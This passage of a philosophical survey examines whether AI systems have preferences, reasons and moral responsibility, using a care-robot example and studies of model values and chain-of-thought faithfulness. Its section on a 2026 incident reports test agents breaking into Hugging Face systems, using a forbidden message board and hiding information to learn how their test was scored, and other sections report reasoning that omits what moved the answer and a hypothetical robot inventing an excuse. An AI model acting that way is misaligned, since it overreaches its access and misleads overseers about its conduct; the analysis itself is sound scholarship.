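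Almost all the tests also give the model the relevant facts already picked out. A typical test might describe an elderly woman who has already taken a sleeping tablet and is asking for another. Ruth's robot would have to find those facts among hours of speech, sensor readings and log entries, with nothing marked as important. Snoswell and colleagues compare the usual method to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. By their count, only one paper gives a model a raw stream of information, and only three test whether a model can tell when it needs more.

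The Cosmos Institute essay and Snoswell and colleagues disagree about Semler's first ability, noticing what is morally relevant. The essay says that models by all appearances have the necessary perceptual abilities, and invites doubters to try the best ones on their own dilemmas. Snoswell and colleagues say that models seem unable to pick out morally relevant features from sound and video the way they can from text. Describing a dilemma to a chatbot cannot settle this, because whoever describes it has already decided what to mention. An agent that works for hours on a company's files would be a better subject, since researchers could check whether it spotted a problem nobody had pointed out.

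### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

To find out what language models value, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property.

They then looked for a scale that would account for the choices. On the scale, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), because a model may not answer the same way every time. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

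P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)).

Φ turns the result into a probability. It gives 50 per cent when the two averages are equal and approaches 100 per cent as the average for *x* rises further above the other. Suppose a clinic for a village has an average utility of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and a library has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.8. The difference in averages is 1 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the clinic in Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of trials.

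| Choice | Difference in averages | Combined spread | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic over library | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Library over parrot | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Clinic over parrot | 2 | 0.85 | 99% |

The scale is informative only if it also predicts choices that the researchers did not use to build it. If the model chose the parrot over the clinic half the time, these numbers would be wrong, and perhaps no other numbers would predict its choices better.

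Mazeika and colleagues found that the scale predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

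Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a scale to a fixed set of choices is easy, and they tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally still prefer A when A has more of what made it attractive. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, used a model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven with 30 other statements. A sequence of seven passed only if the tested model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. The whole sequence failed if, for example, the model chose the fourth version over a given statement in 50 per cent of trials but the fifth in only 48 per cent.

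On average, 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it could reason before answering. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time, but they often failed to apply this judgement elsewhere. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. The mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 scored higher than the full-sized one, though reasoning raised the full-sized model's score from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, perhaps because their training texts contain conflicting views on these subjects.

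The pass rate is an awkward measure of values because a model also passes if it ignores the changes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices clearly followed the strength of the outcome in only 58 per cent of sequences, the smallest share of any model. A version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained as an assistant passed in only 10.1 per cent of sequences, but its choices clearly followed the strength in 87.4 per cent. Opus may have scored highly because it had firm preferences that none of the changes could overturn, or because it largely ignored the changes.

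Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This removes a bias towards "A" or "B" from the results, but it would make a model that always answered "A" look indifferent between every pair of outcomes when it had not compared them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which uses dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed, similarly describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent.

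Models are also inconsistent when they estimate somebody else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, she should be willing to pay £10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' answers were not consistent enough in this way for any single utility function to summarise them. This suggests that some of the incoherence comes from how models answer such questions and not from conflicting values of their own, though it is not direct evidence of what they value.

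These inconsistencies do not show that models lack preferences, because people are inconsistent too. People's choice between two medical programmes can depend on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests models for the same effect. An interpretationist can attribute preferences to a model whenever doing so helps to predict its choices, as it does in many areas. These predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar cases and on subjects about which people disagree, where they would matter most.

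### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A film critic can rank films consistently without being motivated to do anything for the director of her favourite. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models' preferences similarly fail to motivate them. They first fitted a scale to the choices of seven models, and it correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they gave the models tasks such as writing essays, summarising grant proposals and translating from Chinese.

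Each task was part of an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a particular nationality from a terminal illness. In one version the outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking, and in the other it was near the bottom. A panel of three other models judged which entry was better without knowing what the prompts had promised. Zhou and Ackerman made similar comparisons with prompts that differed in other ways.

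| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises no outcome | 40.5% |

The models worked no better for outcomes they ranked high. The result, 51.2 per cent, was indistinguishable from chance. They were able to do better, because they usually did when urged to. On the essays, letting them reason first made no difference either.

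On the dispositional theory of desire, this is evidence that the models did not want the outcomes they chose, because better work was supposed to bring those outcomes about. Someone who thinks the models did want them could reply that the models did not believe in the sponsor. But promises of harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they did not ignore the promises entirely. The defender could answer that developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, and that the wording alone might trigger worse work whether or not the models believed anything would happen.

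The preferences seem to affect some of what models say. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. But these open questions are still about which option is better, and the critic could answer them too.

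A minimal theorist might instead attribute to the models a desire to do what the user asks. Urging them to do well had a large effect, which fits such a desire and, on the dispositional theory, might be enough for one. A model could then care a good deal about following the instructions in the prompt and very little about the thousand lives mentioned there. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that goals might show up in situations they did not test, and that cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models.

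### The reasons a model writes down

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This looks like a record of the model's motivating reasons. To test whether it is, researchers can add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic used this test in 2025 and found that the chain of thought did not always mention the hint (*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*).

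Later work suggests that whether a model mentions a hint in its chain of thought depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A person who did this might be hiding the help she had received, but the model may have learned from human writing that people explain why they reject a bad suggestion and seldom mention a good one. Or it may have used a helpful hint to find the answer and then confirmed it by its own reasoning, in which case the chain of thought would be incomplete but not false.

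Researchers can also edit the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. Suppose a model's reasoning says that Ruth's last tablet was at nine, and a researcher changes this to noon. If the model still refuses on the ground that she has just had a tablet, its refusal did not depend on the sentence about nine o'clock. If it now opens the drawer, the sentence did affect the decision. This is better evidence than finding that the reasoning fails to mention something, because it directly tests what the answer depends on.

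Results vary with the model and the task. One study that *Lie to Me* cites found that reasoning models acknowledged hints much more reliably than other models, although it tested only hints that encourage agreement with the user. The final answer is another source of error. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the gap between models' written reasoning and their answers.

Acting for a reason does not require describing it correctly. If it did, wrongdoers who offer rationalisations, as Gogoshin observes they tend to, would not have acted for reasons. On the standard theory, if the hint moved the model in the right way, it was the model's reason whether or not the model mentioned it. The results matter more for richer accounts. One of Hills's six abilities is identifying the reason why something is wrong, and a model could do that correctly while its own refusal depended on something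 other than that reason. A chain of thought that omits what moved the model is also not reflection in Korsgaard's sense, because it contains no judgement about the inclination behind the act.

Researchers have hardly applied these methods to morality. Of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts*, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of their reasoning, but none tested whether the justification had produced the verdict.

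### Why did the agents do it?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend a total of six days there studying what the agents had done. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

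According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had these messages and transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. If an agent says it wants to know how the scorer works, that is some evidence of its motive. The evidence is stronger if the agent also searches for the scorer's code, studies what it finds, and passes over answers it could have taken.

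Such records have weaknesses. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If many of the agents ran on the same model and read one another's messages, their hundreds of similar explanations are not independent evidence. The experiments with hints also show that the agents' descriptions of their motives may be inaccurate. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent language, as we see faces in clouds. They say researchers should keep what a system does separate from claims about the capacities behind it, but they don't claim that every impression of a mind is wrong.

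Researchers could strengthen the judgement with an experiment based on the definition of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed. They could rerun the test in a sealed environment and give the agents a full explanation of the scorer at the start. If the agents then left other systems alone, they had been trying to get that explanation. If they carried on, researchers could give them the answers too. Agents that stopped only then would have been trying to get the answers.

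A minimal theorist can accept METR's judgement almost as it stands. The agents had a goal that explains their behaviour, and on the dispositional theory they wanted to understand the scorer. This desire was probably not intrinsic, since knowing how a test is scored is useful mainly for scoring well. One of the investigators published a personal account on Planned Obsolescence. A reader of a copy on another site suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that exchanging messages and hiding information helped it do so. This need not conflict with METR's finding, because an agent can want to understand the scorer as a means to completing its task. But the explanation does affect what kind of will the agents' conduct expresses, which on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory depends on what the agents desired for its own sake and which moral desires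 they lacked.

A rich theorist would use the same finding to predict what the agents would do in similar circumstances, but deny that it reveals a motive in the full sense. For Shoemaker, an agent that cared about the scorer would be disposed to feel frustrated when it failed to understand the scorer. For Sripada, the agent would also tend to judge that understanding the scorer was worthwhile. Messages that express frustration or call the search worthwhile are only weak evidence for these attitudes, because a model trained on people's writing could produce such messages without having the attitudes.

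Both theorists should be interested in an agent that declined to take part because it thought another agent was acting maliciously. It identified a moral consideration in its written reasoning and acted accordingly. If an agent in the same position joined in when researchers removed the signs of malice, that would be good evidence that the first agent had responded to a moral reason. The first agent might instead have responded to a rule against malicious activity, and researchers could test for this with a harmful plan that broke no familiar rule.

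### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check a conclusion drawn from a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings, an approach called interpretability. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a scale to a model's choices between outcomes. They then trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict an outcome's place on that scale from the numbers inside the model as it processed a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scale did. The model's internal states therefore carry information about the ranking, so it is not just something the researchers imposed on the model's answers.

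This is progress for a functionalist, who holds that a preference is an inner state with the right role. But a probe can detect information that the model does not use. To show that a state has the role of a preference, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model's choices changed. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest also checking whether the change affects how hard the model works. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to have the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias decreased even in new situations. However, training changes much else in a model, so this result does not show which state was responsible.

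With enough tests of this kind, researchers could establish which facts a model responds to, how stable its goals are, and whether its stated reasons affect its decisions, but they could not establish in the same way whether it feels anything. Semler's zombie would pass every behavioural test that a person passes, and finding a state that works like a preference doesn't show whether having it feels like anything. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that if models' preferences do not motivate them, the feelings that accompany motivation in people may be missing too. But a severely depressed person may feel wretched without being motivated to do anything, so a lack of motivation is weak evidence that a being feels nothing. The evidence is even weaker for a machine, because feeling and motivation might not be linked in it as they are in people.

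Tests of separate answers also leave out how a model's values develop. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that a person exercises a sense of justice and a conception of the good over a whole life. They think a language model that ran for only a few minutes could in principle feel something, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person. Ajayi and colleagues' experiment tests whether a model's preferences are consistent across thousands of brief exchanges, each starting afresh. The result would be the same whether the model had examined its values and kept them or had simply acquired them in training.

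## Design, training and ownership of one's actions

A language model gets whatever values it has from training that people designed. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that this kind of origin prevents any robot from being morally responsible. They think a robot would not be responsible even if it could feel, understand and reflect, because engineers would have built those capacities into it.

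### Ann, Beth and the dean

The argument rests on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which the same two authors had already used in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, loves it and, on reflection, approves of her new life.

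Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two women now have the same relevant psychology, the difference must lie in how they came to have it. Mele explains this in terms of compulsion. A person's value is compelled only if she cannot voluntarily do anything that would enable her to get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Compulsion undermines her autonomy unless she arranged it herself, as a smoker does when she pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for tobacco.

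Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. Their argument has five steps:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous when it acts on compelled values, unless it arranged the compulsion itself.
3. Engineers give every robot its basic goals, and the robot cannot shed them.
4. What the robot does stems from those goals.
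5. So no robot is morally responsible for what it does, whatever other capacities it has.

Mele counts values as compelled in a case closer to the robot's, in which a devil creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place. The devil has not overridden the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent never had any. The case bears on the objection that the dean wronged Beth by destroying values she already had, whereas a robot has no earlier values to destroy.

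A more familiar objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that autonomy depends on the kind of influence, not on whether there is any. They imagine a tyrannical soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, has a crisis, and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing gave him his values, but he was able to shed them. They ask whether we can even imagine the same story about a robot.

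Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a much broader conclusion, that no one deserves blame if earlier causes determine everything we do. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills a man for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists steer Plum's reasoning by remote control as he deliberates. In the second, they only program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trains him to reason that way as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no difference between one case and the next that could affect what Plum deserves, so he concludes that Plum does not deserve blame in any of them.

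Hakli and Mäkelä cannot go this far, because they want a conclusion about robots that does not also apply to people. They have to distinguish the Plum programmed by neuroscientists from the Plum raised by his community, and their main candidate for the difference is the ability to shed one's values.

### Values that nobody can shed

People also seem to have values they cannot shed. A father may be unable to do anything that would make him stop loving his daughter, and he did not bring this about himself. If he runs into a burning house to save her, we still regard the rescue as his own act. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot attribute his autonomy to the fact that nobody engineered his love, because they accept Mele's view that compulsion need not come from an agent.

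They could say instead that people have many basic desires and can use some of them to change others. The mercenary, for example, gave up war because he had come to hate bloodshed. On their view, a robot has an objective, such as a reward function, and would have no motive to do anything without it, even learn. What the robot learns may surprise its designers, but the objective guides all of its learning. Altehenger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from learning. They point out that people also start with inborn desires and acquire new ones, and they think that if people can become responsible despite this, machines can too.

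Not every system resembles the robot with a single fixed objective. The CoinRun program, for example, acquired a different goal from the one its designers had rewarded. A deployed language model may have many dispositions left over from training, some of which conflict. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can use one disposition to weaken another, and the answer may be a matter of degree. A model that cannot alter its own weights cannot reform itself as thoroughly as the mercenary did, but if it has a lasting memory, it might record a resolution and keep to it.

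Retraining may threaten a machine's autonomy more than its original training does. Suppose Ruth's robot has looked after her for a year and has developed settled ways of weighing her safety against her wishes. The manufacturer then replaces these overnight with a policy of keeping her quiet. This resembles what the dean did to Beth much more closely than the original training does.

### Ruthless, whoever made it so

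Altehenger and colleagues have a reply that does not require machines to be autonomous. They claim only that an act can show something bad about the agent, while philosophers who use manipulation cases are mainly asking whether a manipulated person deserves harmful blame. Suppose evil neuroscientists made Travis, the taxi driver, ruthless. It may then be unfair to punish him, but running the man over still expresses his ruthlessness. Altehenger and colleagues say the same about Tesber, the self-driving taxi whose engineers chose its desires.

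This reply is open to question when applied to people. If the dean had made Beth cruel and she had humiliated a student the next morning, her friends would have said that this was not like her, because they would be comparing her conduct with the character the brainwashers had removed. They might have refused to think badly of her. After twenty years of cruelty, they would probably admit that she had become a cruel person.

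Tesber has no earlier character that anyone could cite to argue that the taxi is really considerate. The reply therefore seems stronger for machines than for recently manipulated people, if we are judging only what the machine is like.

### Does history matter?

On a historical theory, an agent's responsibility depends partly on how it came to be the way it is, while on a non-historical theory it depends only on the agent's present psychology. For example, Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them. If autonomy requires nothing more, Beth has it as much as Ann does, and a robot could have it regardless of who designed it.

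Both kinds of theory need to account for design cases, in which someone plans an agent from the beginning instead of interfering with an existing one. In another of Mele's stories, a goddess creates a human embryo in a deterministic world so that the man it grows into, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Nobody brainwashes Ernie, and he thinks and learns as other people do. If the goddess's plan means that he is not responsible, a defender of historical theories must explain why her intention matters, since the same embryo could have formed by chance and led the same life.

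Gudmunsen concludes that designed systems generally cannot be responsible, because they are not autonomous, but that some kinds of design may produce autonomous agents. He thinks the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve. Artificial life researchers build simulated environments in which digital organisms reproduce and change over generations. Gudmunsen suggests that such organisms could come to respond to moral reasons without adopting a designer's values.

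If artificial agents evolved, their values would depend less on anyone's plan, which helps if the trouble with design is that one agent decides what another will care about. This would not satisfy Hakli and Mäkelä, since an evolved organism might be just as unable to shed its values as a programmed robot. If it could shed them, it is unclear why a programmed robot with the same ability would be less autonomous.

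Fischer and Ravizza offer a different historical condition, requiring that the reasons-responsive mechanism behind an action be the agent's own. People make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually as they grow up. A child learns that her choices affect the world and comes to accept that other people may fairly praise or resent her for them. She must also base this view of herself on evidence. Once she has taken responsibility for her ordinary way of deliberating, she owns the actions that later result from it.

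A robot could meet this condition without having chosen its values, but training it to announce that it takes full responsibility would not be enough. Fischer and Ravizza include the requirement of evidence partly to exclude people in whom somebody has implanted the right view of themselves. Ruth's robot would have to learn from her reactions and its own mistakes that its decisions affect her. It would also have to accept that she could fairly resent it, which may be false if resentment is fitting only towards beings that can feel. The condition is awkward for people as well, because a swindler who sincerely believed that nobody is ever a fair target of blame would seem not to own his swindles.

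### Free will without control over one's character

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, rejects the idea that free will requires control over everything that formed one's character. Nobody has such control, and judges do not look for it when they decide whether someone signed a contract freely. They want to know, for instance, whether the person was intoxicated or acting under a compulsion. List proposes three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

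- **Intentional agency:** the agent pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there is more than one thing the agent could do.
- **Causal control:** the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think that an AI system meets these conditions. Suppose the best explanation of why Ruth's robot kept the drawer shut is that it wanted her to be safe. This explanation treats the robot as having had a choice, since it explains why the robot kept the drawer shut instead of opening it. The robot has causal control if it would have opened the drawer had it lacked the intention to protect her, and would have kept it shut in other similar circumstances where it had that intention. The exact pattern of voltages in its circuits does not make this difference,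 because the drawer would usually have stayed shut if the pattern had been slightly different.

The robot's circuits may be deterministic, so that their present state allows only one next state. List replies that the same beliefs and desires could occur with many different circuit states, some of which would lead the robot to open the drawer, so both options are open at the level of beliefs and desires. A sceptic will say that the robot is in only one of those circuit states and can do only one thing from there. List thinks the circuits are the wrong level at which to ask about choice. The sceptic's point would apply equally to people if their brains are deterministic, and almost 60 per cent of philosophers in a recent survey thought free will is compatible with determinism.

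List does not attribute free will to thermostats or simple chess computers, because we can explain them just as well without treating them as agents. He adds that if an AI system is too complex for us to explain without treating it as an agent, we may have reason to attribute free will to it. He treats our need for such explanations as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in, so a system would not necessarily lose its free will if better interpretability removed our ignorance of how it works. Even if engineers could trace every voltage in the robot, its aim of protecting Ruth might still be the best explanation of what it did on many different nights.

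Companies also raise the question of whether an agent that other people set up can act freely. Hakli and Mäkelä developed their argument from a similar one about groups, in which they held that members undermine a group's autonomy by deciding what it is for and how it will reflect on its aims. Kendy Hess, whom List cites, argues that companies are not puppets, since they act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms. List agrees that well-organised groups can have free will.

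List regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly meet all three of his conditions for free will, yet they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. On his view, showing that an AI system has free will removes one obstacle to holding it responsible but leaves open whether it is a moral agent.

### Two accounts of ownership

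Unlike List, Keshet (2026) requires an agent to regard its actions as its own. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, he argues that only an agent capable of commitments can be morally responsible. A woman who makes a promise, for example, understands that she has bound herself to do something. She can later recognise that she has kept or broken the promise, and stand by it or repudiate it. Keshet thinks commitment requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to take an action as one's own. He argues that language models have neither.

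His title refers to how these models produce text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure selects one. Suppose the model controlling Ruth's robot gives "no" a probability of 90 per cent and "yes" 10 per cent when she asks for her second tablet. On about one such night in ten, the robot will say yes and open the drawer, although the situation is the same. Keshet is right that this is not a choice, because no reason favoured "yes" that night. He adds that a model does not deliberate if it merely generates several lines of reasoning and picks the most frequent answer.

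But someone who thinks that models make choices can locate the choice in the model's sensitivity to the log rather than in the random draw. If the log shows that Ruth has not yet had a tablet, the probability of "yes" might rise to 98 per cent, and this looks like a response to a reason. Developers can also set a model to select the most probable token every time, which removes chance but seems to make little difference to whether the model is an agent. Keshet says that free will is not randomness, so his case has to rest on meaning and self-attribution.

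He supports it partly by describing how developers train models to predict the next token in human writing, without using the models' own samples. This is true of the first stage of training, but developers commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A training objective also does not determine which internal states a system will develop to meet it. List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that language models may well acquire beliefs, because beliefs could help them predict text.

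Lu (2026) gives a less demanding account in *Meta-ethics and AI*, according to which an AI system has an ethics of its own if it has three capacities, none of which requires consciousness. It must be able to reason morally, which includes working out which principles it should follow. It must intend to do what is right according to those principles. And it must be able to reflect on them and revise them when it finds an inconsistency.

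Lu compares the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people attributed its success to its enormous search and the rules its designers had given it for evaluating positions. AlphaGo later found strategies that professional Go players began to study and adopt. Lu thinks the best explanation of its play is that it had acquired an understanding of the game. Similarly, if a system's moral conduct is novel and people can learn from it, the best explanation may be that the system has moral capacities of its own.

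The comparison with AlphaGo gives Lu too little support, because Lu's three conditions require a system to derive its own principles. AlphaGo developed its own strategies, but its designers gave it the aim of winning. A machine might likewise find new ways to apply its makers' values without having any values of its own.

| | Keshet | Lu |
|---|---|---|
| What ownership requires | Commitments that mean something to the system and that it attributes to itself | Moral reasoning, intention and reflection that explain its conduct better than outside rules do |
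| Is it enough that a state functions as a person's would? | No | Yes, for having an ethics of one's own |
| Do current language models qualify? | No | No |
| Is a system that qualifies morally responsible? | Not necessarily, since the conditions are only necessary | Open |

Lu argues that current models cannot reason morally, because they cannot work out for themselves which moral principles to follow. A model can easily write an argument for adopting one principle over another, so researchers need to test whether such an argument changes how the model then behaves.

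### Evidence of ownership

Suppose Ruth's robot refuses her anything with a slight medical risk but lets her stand on a wobbly stepladder. A researcher points out that the two decisions conflict. If the robot is capable of the reflection Lu describes, it should revise its view of risk, and its later decisions about icy paths should change too, although nobody has mentioned ice. The researcher should also test the robot by accusing it of inconsistencies that do not exist. If it changes its view just as readily, it is probably deferring to the researcher.

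Novelty is harder to use as evidence of ownership in ethics than in Go, because almost any principle a language model proposes may come from its training data. But a nurse who learned all her principles from her mother can still own them. We can judge ownership better by what she does when her principles conflict, or when somebody gives her a good reason to doubt them, than by whether she thought of them herself.

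Some of Keshet's claims can also be tested. He cites studies in which models that process images or sound still relied mainly on text. It would count in a robot's favour if its statements about Ruth's breathing matched the oxygen monitor even when a written note suggested otherwise. Keshet also observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Researchers could have the robot promise to wake Ruth at seven, then see whether it keeps the promise when a more convenient option appears and whether it admits a failure without prompting. They could also insert a forged promise into its log. If the robot treated the forgery exactly like its own promise, it might only be following whatever the log contained, though a forgetful person could make the same mistake about a forged note.

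Lu would accept good results on such tests as evidence of ownership. A perfect mimic might also pass them, but Lu thinks this possibility alone is no reason to reject the best explanation of what a system does. Keshet would ask whether the promise meant anything to the robot. He holds that behaving as a person would does not establish this, and he does not say what would, apart from better grounding in the world.

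## Forms of responsibility and the psychology each requires

Suppose Ruth's robot promises to wake her at seven but lets her sleep until nine, and she misses a hospital appointment. Her daughter might think worse of the robot, ask it to justify what it did, or resent it and want it punished. When a nurse lets people down, they often respond in all three ways at once. With a machine, we need to consider these responses separately, because it could have the psychology that makes one appropriate but lack what another requires.

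### Three forms

In 1996 Gary Watson distinguished two forms of responsibility. We hold someone responsible in the sense of attributability when we take her action to show what she values. We hold her responsible in the sense of accountability when we make a demand of her and think it fair for her to suffer for ignoring it. David Shoemaker later added a third form, answerability. He links attributability to a person's character, answerability to her judgement about what she has reason to do, and accountability to her regard for other people.

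A person can be responsible in one sense but not another. A mother may go on loving a son who steals from her, although she agrees that he has given her every reason to stop. Her love shows something about her that we can admire or regret, but asking her to justify it would be pointless because it never rested on reasons. A swindler who cannot see other people's interests as reasons may still be able to explain why he chose each victim. He is answerable for the fraud, but he may not be accountable for it if accountability requires a capacity for regard for others.

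Some philosophers reject the division. Angela Smith argues that holding someone responsible for an attitude always involves a demand, at least in principle, that she justify it. Her view is a problem for Altehenger and colleagues. They say that Tesber, the taxi that runs a man over for profit, is blameworthy in the attributability sense, but they do not claim that it owes anyone a justification. If Smith is right, Tesber would be blameworthy only if someone could sensibly demand a justification from it.

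The table includes accounts from earlier sections and two new ones, Daniel Tigard's and the one in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Some of these philosophers do not use the three labels, so the table groups them by what they require of an agent.

| Form | What the agent needs | What others may do | Who claims it for AI | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Desires or values that its action expresses | Admire or disapprove of it | Altehenger and colleagues, for some present or near-future systems | Véliz, because a being without feelings values nothing |
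| Answerability | Judgements about reasons that guide its action | Ask it for a justification and criticise the answer | Tigard | Keshet, because language models cannot make commitments or own their actions |
| Accountability | Regard for others' claims and, on some views, the ability to suffer | Resent, sanction or punish it | Semler, for a possible agent without feelings | Sparrow and Himma, for machines without feelings; Schmitz and Bryson, because penalties cannot reliably dissuade machines |

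Floridi and Sanders are not in the last row, because they call a machine "accountable" only in the sense that it is the source of a harm. Gogoshin's robot counts as responsible because it reliably complies with moral norms, but she allows that blaming it might be pointless, so it does not fit neatly in any row.

### Answerability and explanations on request

Tigard argued in 2021 that people can hold machines responsible in the answerability sense. When we hold a person answerable, we ask why she acted as she did, she gives her grounds, and we accept them or object. A machine could take part in this exchange if it could give the grounds for its decisions, even if it could not feel hurt by a penalty.

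If Ruth's daughter asks why the robot let her mother sleep, the robot might say that Ruth's oxygen had been low all night and that it judged rest more important than the appointment. The daughter can object that the appointment was about Ruth's breathing. If the robot accepts this and gives hospital visits more weight from then on, the exchange has achieved much of what it would have with a nurse.

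Language models have made such exchanges common but harder to interpret. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that people could once hold responsible anything that could speak and reason, so nobody had a chance to see whether something could speak and reason without being responsible. A language model can produce the reasoning, but that does not show whether anyone can hold it responsible.

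According to a reply to the post, language models cannot make amends, pay penalties or be made to do anything, nobody can rely on their testimony, and they have no continuing existence as a single thing. Some of this is less true of a robot with tools and a lasting memory, which could at least rebook Ruth's appointment. Unreliable testimony is a more serious problem for answerability. In the experiments with hints, models' written reasoning sometimes left out what had changed their answers. If the robot failed to wake Ruth because its alarm program crashed, and then made up the story about her oxygen, her daughter would learn nothing from its answer about how it weighs rest against appointments.

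People also give false explanations, and they remain answerable. A nurse who oversleeps and blames the traffic still owes Ruth an explanation. A shy nurse who can barely put her reasons into words owes one as much as an articulate colleague does. It is fitting to ask them for explanations because they can judge what they have reason to do, and act on that judgment. Fluency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being answerable.

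To help determine whether the robot is answerable, researchers could edit its written reasoning or point out a real inconsistency in its decisions, as in the tests described earlier. They could also tell it that it had made a decision it never made, then ask why. If it defended the invented decision as readily as its own, its justifications would be poor evidence of its judgement.

timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, argues that language models meet most or all of the usual conditions for moral responsibility. They consider other people's interests when giving advice, for example, and a strong argument can persuade them. The blogger then asks whether the responsible party is the model or the particular instance of it that made the choice, and leans towards the instance, because instances of a model share little or no memory.

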